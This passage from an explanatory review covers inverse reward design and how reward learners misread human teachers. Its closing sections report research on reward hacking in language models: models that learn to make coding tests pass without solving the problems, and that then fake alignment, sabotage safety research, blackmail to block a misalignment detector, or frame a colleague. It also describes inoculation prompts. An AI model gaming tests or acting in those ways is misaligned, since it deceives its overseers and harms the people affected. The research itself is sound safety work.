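In the two conditions with labels, the inferring robot entered lava in a smaller share of runs than the literal robot. The pattern was essentially the same with raw observations, where neither Alice nor the robot had any concept of lava. Many different weightings of the 50 measurements lead to the same behavior on grass and dirt but disagree about lava, and that disagreement was enough to keep the robot away from it. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reprints the chart of these results. The chart gives no exact figures, but its scale goes up to 40 percent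 of runs for the conditions with labels and 80 percent for the other two.

Every robot did much worse with classifier features. The classifier assigns each cell to a known terrain before the reward function evaluates it, so it is fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target. The inference is also harder, because the robot has to find weights that explain the behavior using features the classifier has distorted.

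### How much of the gain is caution

A reviewer of the paper for NIPS (2017) observed that the gain appeared with a risk-averse planner. In a preliminary comparison on the two conditions with labels, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the inference the same and varied the planning. A robot that assumed the worst separately for each cell was substantially more robust than one that assumed a single worst set of weights for the whole route. They suspect this is because the robot had only a limited sample of weights, so planning for the whole route required one sampled set to be pessimistic about every terrain at once.

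The robot also needed a reference point, because the inference determines how much better one route is than another but not the absolute reward of either. The best choice was to score routes relative to the average features of the training behavior. A robot that plans this way tries to reproduce its training behavior when it is uncertain.

A maximizer could be cautious in much the same way without inferring anything about Alice. It would keep her numbers for grass and dirt and add a heavy penalty for any cell unlike those in training. On the map above, it would also walk around the lava. It might do well with raw observations too, since lava produces unusual measurements. In the reward hacking condition, it might do well if it checked whether its two sensors agreed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their robot only with a literal maximizer, so Lavaland doesn't show that avoiding lava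 requires inference.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a similarly cautious learner, which still trains on a proxy reward but makes smaller updates where the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward.

Inference should have a clearer advantage with familiar things whose value the training left open. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is training an assistant to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye, a flight with an overnight leg. When told only to minimize the price, the assistant picks a $6 red-eye with a layover. Alice adds a penalty for layovers, and the assistant switches to the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She considers the job done, but on its next search the assistant buys a cheap red-eye, because its reward function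 still has no penalty for red-eyes.

A maximizer that avoids the unfamiliar would make the same mistake, because red-eyes were on the list during training. An inferring assistant can work out that the $7 flight would have ranked first with or without a penalty for red-eyes, so Alice's reward gives little evidence of whether she minds them. It can then be cautious about red-eyes even though it has seen them before.

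### Inference without caution

Another reviewer had asked for a test in which a person supplies the reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes letting designers write a separate proxy reward for each training environment, instead of one that works in all of them. The robot multiplies together the evidence from each proxy, as the 2014 household robot did with the evidence from each reward or punishment.

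In one study of this method in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, 30 online participants used sliders to set the weights for five types of terrain until the robot's route matched one they had been shown. They did this once for each of five maps separately and once for all five together. The researchers then measured the robot's *regret*, or how far its result fell short of the best achievable one, on 100 new maps. When the robot used inference, it planned with the average of the weights it inferred to be possible, so its planning was not specifically risk-averse.

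Writing a separate reward for each map took participants less time than writing one reward for all five. They also rated it easier (5.5 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale), and it produced lower regret. This comparison combines the effects of better inference and an easier task for the designer. A narrower comparison used only the single reward for all five maps, and tested a robot that took it literally against one that treated it as evidence of the designer's aim. Treating it as evidence also lowered regret, although Hadfield-Menell gives no significance test for that difference.

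A second study had 60 people design rewards for a simulated robot arm moving around a table, a vase and a person. Separate rewards again led to lower regret, even when the robot applied the same kind of inference to the single reward.

A further experiment with 80 people varied how many different rewards would have produced the right route on a map. When few rewards worked, people took longer to find one, but regret on new maps was lower because finding a reward that worked ruled out more of the alternatives.

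Averaging can improve on a literal reading when the training maps contain evidence about what matters in the new ones. It did not help the robot at the edge of the lava, because the robot's average estimate was no more informative than Alice's zero. Lavaland tested inference and caution together on a feature for which training supplied no evidence, so any benefit had to come mostly from caution.

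### The price of caution, and the value of asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. In the table above, going around the unknown terrain saves 14 points if the terrain is harmful, but loses 6 if it is neutral and 26 if it is valuable. If all three are equally likely, caution loses an average of 6 points per trip. Caution helps on average only if unfamiliar things are more often bad than good, or if the worst outcomes are much worse than the best ones are good. Real lava meets that condition because it destroys the robot, but a new kind of paving probably doesn't, and the proxy doesn't indicate which one the robot is facing.

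The robot could ask Alice to look at the terrain and tell it which route to take. It would then earn −8, −2 or +18, an average of about 2.7, compared with −2 for always crossing and −8 for always going round. Hadfield-Menell proves a general version of this in the dissertation, for a robot that can act, wait for a person's permission or switch itself off. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The benefit shrinks as the person becomes less reliable, so a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

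The original method learns only which behavior was best in training. Mindermann and colleagues' *active inverse reward design* turns the design process into a series of questions, including choices between rewards that are all wrong. In the ticket example, Alice chooses between two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would buy the $6 red-eye, and the other would buy an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, which shows that she would pay more than $2 extra to avoid a red-eye.

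The program picks the question that it estimates will reveal the most about the true reward. It can have the designer choose from a short list of complete reward functions, or it can fix most of the weights and let the designer set the rest.

They tested this in simulation with 20 questions per run. In one task, the learner chose among 100 flights with 20 features each, and in the other it moved around a grid with 20 objects that it should approach or avoid. It learned in one training environment, and they measured its regret in 100 new ones. Active questions led to substantially lower regret than the original method and often identified the true reward exactly. Even short lists chosen at random did better than the original method after as few as five questions, although longer lists were more informative at the start.

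The learner planned with its average estimate, so caution can't explain this gain. But the designers were simulated with the same model that the learner assumed, including the same value of β. A question also provides no evidence about lava if none of the rewards it offers can lead the robot through lava in the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues suggested choosing the training environments as well as the questions.

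*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) treats a written reward as evidence about the designer's aim, using a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane. The designer writes a reward that works in a few traffic situations. From it, the program infers a range of possible true rewards, then searches a large collection of other situations for the one that would narrow the range most. The designer is then prompted for a reward that works there too. The current reward tends to fail in the situations the program finds. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles.

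With simulated designers, this method reduced regret in new situations faster than picking situations at random or picking the most crowded ones. It also did better than driving with the designer's latest reward taken literally. He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards over four rounds. Because the true reward was unknown, the researchers counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and leaving the road. The method led to the fewest violations on average in situations held back for testing. Some of the situations it proposed ended in near misses that broke none of the seven rules, so a search for violations alone would have missed them.

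This approach gathers better evidence before deployment instead of relying on caution during it. It could handle lava only if someone had included lava among the situations it can propose. According to He and Dragan, it works best when the development set covers everything the car will encounter, and a very different world would still expose the car to failures nobody had anticipated.

### When the proxy did not work in training

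All these methods assume that the designer's proxy produced good behavior in the environment it was written for. Suppose Alice forgot to add an extra penalty for grass and never watched the robot on the training map, where it would have crossed the lawn. By the same calculation as before, the robot would be 88 percent sure that she doesn't mind grass, and with β at 1 it would be 98 percent sure. Lowering β protects the robot from her mistakes, but also makes it learn less from what she got right.

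Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their model treats a designer's errors as independent accidents and leaves out systematic errors. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) instead assumes that people could specify their preferences given enough time, but are unsure which specification is right when they have almost no time. A rushed designer may not have tested the proxy.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the proxy doesn't depend on the environment once the true reward is fixed. If that were true of Alice's proxy, we would have no reason to trust her reward value for lava less than her value for grass just because her training map had no lava.

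Even when the assumption holds, it may not be enough. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) treats a written reward as an attempt to produce behavior that meets the user's expectations. In its tests on standard planning problems, inverse reward design led to behavior that violated those expectations in almost every case. The paper's method did significantly better, but it could ask the user questions, which the original form of inverse reward design can't do.

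Finally, the true objective has to be among those the robot considers. If the Lavaland robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighting of those values would match what Alice wants. Mindermann and colleagues tested a milder case, in which the true reward depended on combinations of features but the learner assumed each feature counted separately. The learner became confident about the reward but had high regret in new environments.

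## Mistakes about the teacher that cancel the advantage

An inferring learner can consider the right aim and still settle on a wrong one because it misjudges how the teacher turns an aim into feedback. Trainers who praised a virtual dog for stepping onto any path tile misled a learner that treated praise as a judgment of the move. A robot that relies on an untested proxy can become certain that its designer doesn't mind grass. A learner can also be wrong about what the teacher's silences mean, or about the teacher's motives, biases and options.

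Most research on these mistakes compares inferrers that have the right model of the teacher with inferrers that have a wrong one. It usually studies learning from demonstrations, which contain no reward for a maximizer to collect. The results therefore show how much a mistake hurts an inferrer's performance, but rarely whether maximizing the feedback would have worked better. Only the work on silence made that comparison.

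### What silence means

The household robot of 2014 used a teacher model that Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, examine in detail. ε is the chance that the teacher misjudges a move, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the chances of silence after moves the teacher judges right and wrong. Silence then follows moves that really are right or wrong with these probabilities:

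P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

If a teacher praises freely but seldom punishes (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9, ε = 0.1), the chance of silence is 18 percent after a right move and 82 percent after a wrong one, so each silence divides the learner's odds that the move is right by about 4.6. After three silences, a learner that started at even odds puts the odds at about 95 to 1 that the move is wrong.

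Now suppose the teacher usually stays silent when satisfied and speaks up mainly when something is wrong, so the true values are the other way round. Silence then follows 82 percent of right moves, and there is a 55 percent chance that three right moves will all be met with silence. If that happens, the learner again concludes the odds are 95 to 1 against the move, but this time the move is right. Explicit feedback doesn't correct the error, because this teacher follows a right move with praise 9 percent of the time and mistaken punishment 9 percent of the time, and on average the two cancel out.

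The opposite mistake is to treat silence as approval when the teacher ignores wrong moves. A learner that does this will tend to keep whichever wrong move it tried first.

A learner can protect itself by assuming that μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal. Both formulas then reduce to μ, so silence has no effect on the odds. MacGlashan and colleagues recommend this when the teacher's habits are unknown. The assumption removes the harm, but also any benefit from silences that carry information.

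Loftin and colleagues measured both effects with simulated teachers. Their learner had to work out which of 192 tasks the teacher had in mind on a 15-by-15 grid, where a task consisted of one of 48 goals and a rule about which obstacles to avoid. The table gives the average number of steps before the right task became the most likely one:

| Teacher's real habit | Learner works out the habit | Assumes equal silence rates | Assumes silence means "wrong" | Assumes silence means "right" |
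|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on nearly every move | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Praises right moves, ignores wrong ones | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Punishes wrong moves, ignores right ones | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

When the teacher was often silent, learners that ignored the silence learned two to four times slower, and those that took it to mean the opposite of what the teacher intended usually failed to learn. These mistakes did much less harm when the teacher commented on nearly everything.

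These learners infer a whole task, not a separate action for each state, so misinterpreting the teacher's silence changes their behavior in every state, including those where they have never received feedback.

A learner that misreads silence can also lose the persistence that Ho and colleagues expected from inference. Suppose a teacher who praises right moves and ignores wrong ones praises a move five times, then leaves the room. With the numbers above, each word of praise multiplies the odds that the move is right by 9, bringing them to 59,049 to 1. If an inferring learner doesn't notice that the teacher has gone, eight silent repetitions are enough to turn it against the move. Over the same eight repetitions, a maximizer that averages its feedback and counts silence as zero would lower its estimate from 1 to about 0.38. It would keep making the move, because that estimate is still higher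 than its estimate for any move it has never tried.

### Silence with human trainers

Trainers differ too much for a learner to safely assume any one feedback style. Loftin and colleagues classified 227 training sessions with volunteers, many of whom had trained dogs. In 125 sessions, the trainer usually praised right moves and ignored wrong ones, and in 93 the trainer usually responded to both. The trainer mainly punished in only six sessions and rarely responded at all in three. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, responded to both kinds of move more often, in 151 of 178 sessions with a dog on the screen.

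A teacher's habits can also change during a lesson. In the first volunteer study, participants ended about 15 percent of sessions with a different habit than they started with. One participant rewarded every correct response at first, then only some of them at random, and ignored mistakes throughout. Silence was therefore much weaker evidence of a mistake by the end of that lesson than at the start, but the model gives it the same meaning throughout.

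The volunteers taught an animated dog to chase rats, which appeared at 12 points around the edge of the screen. The inferring dog kept a separate belief about the right direction for each point. Two maximizing dogs chose the direction with the highest average feedback, counting praise as 1 and punishment as −1. One ignored silence, and the other counted it as 0. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) first reported the results. The inferring dog learned a completely correct policy in 53 percent of sessions, and the maximizers did so in 17 and 19 percent.

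Interpreting silence can't explain this gap, because the inferring dog assumed that trainers were silent equally often after right and wrong moves, and so ignored silence too. Part of the gap could come from how the learners handled repeated key presses. The inferring dog counted only the last press after each move, which let trainers correct a slip, while the maximizers added up all the presses. Chuang and colleagues later showed that a learner that infers a separate action for each state is close to a short-sighted maximizer. The task also gave the maximizers no opportunity to find positive reward cycles, since the dog's move didn't affect where the next rat appeared, and nobody tested the dogs on anything new.

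In a second study with 43 volunteers, the dog tried to learn the trainer's habit. For each point on the screen, it chose the direction with the highest score:

score = α · (praises − punishments) + β · silences

α is always positive, because praise always counts in favor of a move. To set β, the dog weighs every combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ by how well it explains the feedback so far. β is negative if this trainer has mostly been silent after moves that now look wrong, and positive if the silences mostly followed moves that look right. This dog learned a completely correct policy in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for the one that ignored silence. The benefit appeared late in training, once the dog had enough explicit feedback to work out what silence meant. The study did not include a maximizer.

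Loftin and colleagues note that a maximizer could also give silence a value that fits the trainer, but it would still behave differently from an inferrer. Suppose silence signals approval and is worth a little less than praise. Each silence after a praised move then lowers the move's average value, which may eventually lead the maximizer to try another move, while the inferrer becomes more confident that the move is right.

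*Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* (Peng, Loftin and colleagues) tested the goal-inferring version on people other than its designers. Thirty online workers taught a dog to carry out commands such as "move the red bag to the blue room", and it learned the right behavior in 90 percent of tasks. When the dog took small, quick steps, success fell to 78 percent. Reaction time may be the reason, since the model applies feedback to the latest move, and by the time a teacher responds to one move, a quick dog has already made another.

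### Teachers who make a point

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call people *literal* if they simply pursue their aim and *pedagogic* if they choose their behavior to teach that aim.

In their example, a robot watches a person to learn whether it may walk on the grass. The grass and the pavement are equally good routes. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on it half the time, while a pedagogic person always does, to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot starts out 50 percent sure that grass is forbidden, then sees someone on the pavement. It becomes 67 percent sure if it assumes the person is literal, and certain if it assumes the person is pedagogic.

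A robot that takes a teacher literally is only less sure than it should be, but a robot that expects teaching will draw a confident false conclusion whenever a literal person happens to choose the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that expecting teaching is the riskier assumption in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff U:

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

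A "literal robot" assumes a literal person, and a "pedagogic robot" assumes a pedagogic one. The two outer inequalities hold because each robot responds optimally to the person it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person tries to help a literal robot, and the proof assumes that this attempt does no harm. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

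The ranking is relevant to Lazarski and Fisac's building game, where the robot interpreted a block at the side as a deliberate signal that the person wanted shape A. A person who wants shape B and doesn't think about the robot may also choose the side, and the robot would then build A.

To see how real people behave, Milli and Dragan used routes that 60 online participants had walked through a colored grid. Each of the three tile colors could either be safe or subtract 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. In the literal condition, participants earned points only for their own route. In the other condition, they also earned the points of a learner who would study their route. The robots had to guess the reward function from these routes.

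As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal participants than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot even with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. The pedagogic robot used a respected model from cognitive science, with parameters chosen to match this kind of data.

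This is partly because people who try to teach don't always manage it. The pedagogic model fit only 70 percent of participants in the teaching condition better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points to 90 percent, while the literal robot's barely changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead after that drop, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

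Milli and Dragan then gave the robot a mixed model that predicted the participants much better, but the robot's guesses did not improve. They show how a model can predict behavior better and still be worse for inference, using an example of nine choices made under two possible aims. Six of the choices would occur under only one aim, so they identify it whatever probability the model gives them, while the other three are ambiguous. One model predicts all nine choices four times as well as its rival because it predicts those six better. Yet it gives the true aims a combined probability of 12.5 percent, against 14.8 percent for the rival, which is better at judging which aim an ambiguous choice suggests. Fitting a teacher model to more data therefore doesn't guarantee better conclusions about what the teacher wants.

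### Teachers who don't look far ahead

People's mistakes are often systematic, but the usual model of human error, *noisy rationality*, assumes that they are random and that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with biases such as optimism, loss aversion and short-sightedness, and measured how well a robot could infer their rewards.

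In one grid, a person can reach a nearby reward at the bottom or a more distant one at the top. Someone who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the distant reward and walks to the near one. The robot assumes that the person considered both and concludes that the near reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

For example, suppose the distant reward is worth 4, the near one is worth either 1 or 4, and the robot thinks both values are equally likely. Ignoring discounting and with β at 1, a noisily rational person would choose the near reward 5 percent of the time if it were worth 1, and half the time if it were worth 4. After seeing one trip to the near reward, the robot is 91 percent sure that it is worth 4, and after two trips it is 99 percent sure. But the short-sighted person would have gone there either way, so the trips contain no information about its value, and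 a robot that ignored them would have stayed at 50 percent.

Chan and colleagues found that this can happen on average too. When the robot modeled biased people as noisily rational, it could assign the true reward a lower probability than it did before seeing any behavior. This is the clearest case of inference doing harm, although the comparison is with a robot that learned nothing, not one that learned by maximizing feedback.

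A teacher's biases can also help a learner that knows about them. In a simulated driving task, the robot had to work out which of four rewards a driver was pursuing. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged the same way under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough, which revealed more about what they wanted.

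The learner doesn't need an exact description of the bias. In many of the simulations, knowing only what kind of bias a person had led to much better inference than assuming the person's mistakes were random. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as a low discount factor in place of a fixed planning horizon, was better than assuming none.

### Options the teacher didn't have

A choice reveals a preference only in relation to the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

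Learners can make the same mistake with rewards and punishments. In the virtual dog experiments, a few treats were the strongest reward available. A learner that thought its trainer could have given a whole steak would take the treats as weak praise. A teacher who has left the room can't respond, so a learner that reads meaning into the silence is also wrong about the teacher's options.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated the best route available to them through grids containing lava. The robot had its own list of the routes it thought the person could have shown. They compared its performance with what it would have achieved using the correct list, so negative regret means that the mistake happened to help:

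| Could the person choose the best route on either list? | Error in the robot's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Missing some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Includes options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, because using the wrong list often didn't change the robot's behavior. If the person would have shown the same route with either list, and each list is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, the expected regret is exactly zero, because the benefit from confusing the lists in one direction cancels any harm from confusing them in the other.

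The last row contains the worst results, with regret as high as 24.7. In one case, the person had only poor routes to choose from and picked the least bad. That route was also the longest on the robot's list and crossed the most lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted a long route through lava, which was the opposite of what the person wanted. This error can happen only if the robot's list leaves out the even worse routes that the person rejected.

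Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest giving the robot a long list of options. That makes a complete reversal less likely, but it isn't always safe. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's list also included a route that avoided lava by never reaching the goal. That extra route gave the robot a badly wrong belief, with a regret of 0.67.

### How accurate the teacher model has to be

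No model of a person will be exact, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can. For any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, they construct a person whose behavior is almost identical to the model's, but whose true reward is so different from the one the robot infers that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

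The construction changes the person's behavior only at the exact actions that the robot observed. For example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and generally prefers numbers near a target that the robot doesn't know. The robot sees 0.9 and guesses that the target is near 1. But when the target is close to 0, this person instead picks a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the robot knew this, it would take 0.9 as overwhelming evidence that the target is near 0.

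Few people are like that, and Hong and colleagues identify a condition that excludes such cases. They require the logarithm of the probability of each action to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, which means that it has a single peak and falls away from it at least as fast as a certain parabola. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises can't become attractive again as it rises further. The expected error then has a limit:

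E[‖inferred reward − true reward‖²] ≤ (2/c) · D

D measures how much the person's real behavior differs from the teacher model's. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probability distributions, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c is larger when the peak is sharper. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error in the reward.

The condition can fail in simple navigation tasks, so Hong and colleagues also ran experiments. Ten people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad in a game, and many crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then gradually shifted the robot's model of the teacher from a near-perfect pilot toward the imitation. The robot's estimate of the landing pad's position became steadily more accurate, with no sudden failures.

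This is encouraging about the inferred reward, but less so about transfer. Hong and colleagues could not put an upper limit on the loss of performance in a new environment, because in some environments a tiny difference between two rewards leads to a large difference in results. They also assume that perfect knowledge of the teacher would identify a single reward, which sets aside the degeneracy problem.

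Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors do no damage, even with unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Teacher model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
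|---|---|---|
| The teacher always acts optimally | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the teacher takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong level of noise |
| The teacher balances reward against keeping their actions varied (maximum causal entropy) | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on variety |

A learner that wrongly assumes noisy rationality can therefore still find the best policy, if it only needs one for the environment where it watched the teacher. This does not apply to Chan and colleagues' short-sighted person, because walking to the near reward was not the best action.

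None of the three models can guarantee the right policy if the learner is wrong about the teacher's discount factor or about the consequences of actions. Skalse and Abate find the discount factor result surprising because researchers often choose that number somewhat arbitrarily. Hong and colleagues show that, under their condition, a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect on the inferred reward. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result, which uses a stricter standard that requires the best policies to stay exactly the same. Skalse and Abate expect that nearly correct values would lead to similar policies, but leave this for later work.

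Narrowing the list of possible aims can also help. If only one transition in the environment carries reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. It also made no difference for the household robot of 2014, because the shortest way to finish any of its tasks was best at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

### Separating aims from mistakes

A learner might try to avoid all these errors by inferring the teacher's biases along with the aim. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't separate the two. They describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

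Someone who walks to the kitchen may want to be there and plan well. They may want to avoid the kitchen and plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what they should. Or they may want nothing and walk there out of habit. All three explanations predict every step perfectly, so watching the person in more houses won't show which one is right. A learner that picks the wrong explanation can end up with at least half the maximum possible regret.

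Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Describing a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy takes little more than describing the policy, so this explanation is among the simplest. A realistic account of a person's aims and biases is longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to its length, so "wants the kitchen and plans sensibly" is about as simple as "hates the kitchen and plans perversely". These results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

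The same ambiguity exists for praise and punishment. In the silence model, a teacher who misjudges 10 percent of moves gives the same feedback as one who wants the opposite moves and misjudges 90 percent of them. The learner avoids the second explanation only because its designers assumed a low error rate. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because observation can't supply them. They also point out that people often agree about when someone is irrational, which suggests that they share these assumptions and that a designer could build them in.

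This helps to explain when a learner can discover its teacher's habits. The rat-chasing dog succeeded because it had to learn only two numbers about the teacher's silence and assumed that praise meant approval. More ambitious attempts have had less success. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues describe the benefit over assuming noisy rationality as very limited. Shah's team attributed the limited benefit to their neural network, which was less reliable than exact planning.

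Recent systems get some of that prior knowledge from people. The 2025 Minecraft assistant did best with a simulated partner modeled partly on real players, and Hwang and colleagues' 2026 reward models relied on the teacher's stated reasons.

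## Language models given the same reward with different explanations

The robots in earlier experiments had to infer what a reward meant from their teacher's behavior and their designers' assumptions. Developers can tell a language model in words what a reward means. Researchers can therefore keep the reward fixed, change only the explanation, and see how the model behaves on other tasks.

### Cheating with and without permission

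Developers often train language models to program by rewarding code that passes tests. A model can sometimes earn this reward without solving the problem, for example by making the program exit before any test runs. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns such tricks. They gave models hints about the tricks, then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the tricks worked.

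The models learned to cheat at coding. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), they also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people, sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their developers' aims. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces many other kinds.

MacDiarmid's team also tried telling the models during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable. The models still cheated, but emergent misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent in tests that left out this permission, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). This technique is called *inoculation prompting*, and Anthropic has started using it to train its Claude models. The team also tried safety training on chat-like prompts, which eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests. But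 up to 70 percent of the misalignment remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent.

Jose and Stastny repeated the central comparison with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hinted at tricks such as exiting early or hard-coding the expected answers. In some runs, they added a line such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". As a control, they trained other models in a version of the environment without the loopholes.

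They then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming. An automated auditor probed each model with 101 scenarios. In another test, the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system for detecting misalignment. In a third, it worked as a trading assistant and could expand its role at the firm by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat without permission became clearly more misaligned. Those that had learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that never cheated.

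All the cheating models were trained to maximize the same kind of reward, and those with permission to cheat earned it the same way as those without. The comparison is therefore between ways of interpreting a reward, not between a learner that maximizes reward and one that infers intent. Unlike in inverse reward design, the developer supplies the explanation, and the model continues to maximize reward.

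The result doesn't always replicate. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, rebuilt the experiment with other open models. The models reliably learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned. The prompt that asked for cheating led to the highest average misalignment, the opposite of Anthropic's result. The researchers agreed with a reader that the low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made it hard to draw conclusions about inoculation.

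### Inoculating against bad examples

Two papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the technique in October 2025. Their models learned by copying example answers (supervised fine-tuning), so there was no reward to maximize.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4.1 to answer math questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an instruction mentioning either habit in the training prompts, the model picked up both and applied them to unrelated questions. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish" and that line was removed after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

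They then trained models on three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment: code with hidden security flaws, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the broader misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to teach models a useful skill from flawed examples. In one experiment, every example solution passed the test shown in the prompt by hard-coding its answer. The inoculated models were trained with prompts that asked for this kind of code. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model later wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it had learned the task's format and the programming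 language's syntax without learning to cheat.

The same method reduced three other habits:

- **A false clue.** Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in training, and the test reversed this pattern. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the false clue had cost.
- **Flattery.** The model learned to solve math problems from examples in which the user was always right. Most prompts that asserted the user was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later.
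- **Abuse.** The model learned to write persuasive replies from examples that were also toxic. Four of the five prompts reduced the toxicity.

Small changes in wording could matter a lot. In the math task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

Later results are mixed. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters, and a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) rebuilt the math task to prevent shortcuts. Inoculated models rarely both corrected the user's mistake and gave the right answer, so inoculation may suppress a bad habit without teaching the behavior that should replace it.

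### Why the prompt might work

In the explanation closest to intent inference, a model links cheating to other bad conduct because the two often appear together in its training text. If it learns to cheat against its developer's wishes, it may also move toward that other conduct. Permission breaks the link, because a model that cheats with permission is only doing as it was told. MacDiarmid and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind.

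Tan and colleagues offer a simpler account, in which the prompt makes the training examples less surprising. Suppose a model would normally answer in Spanish 1 percent of the time. If we treat the answer as a single choice, standard training pushes the model toward Spanish in proportion to 1 minus that probability, or 0.99. If the prompt has already raised the probability to 95 percent, that factor is only 0.05, so training does little to change the model's general behavior.

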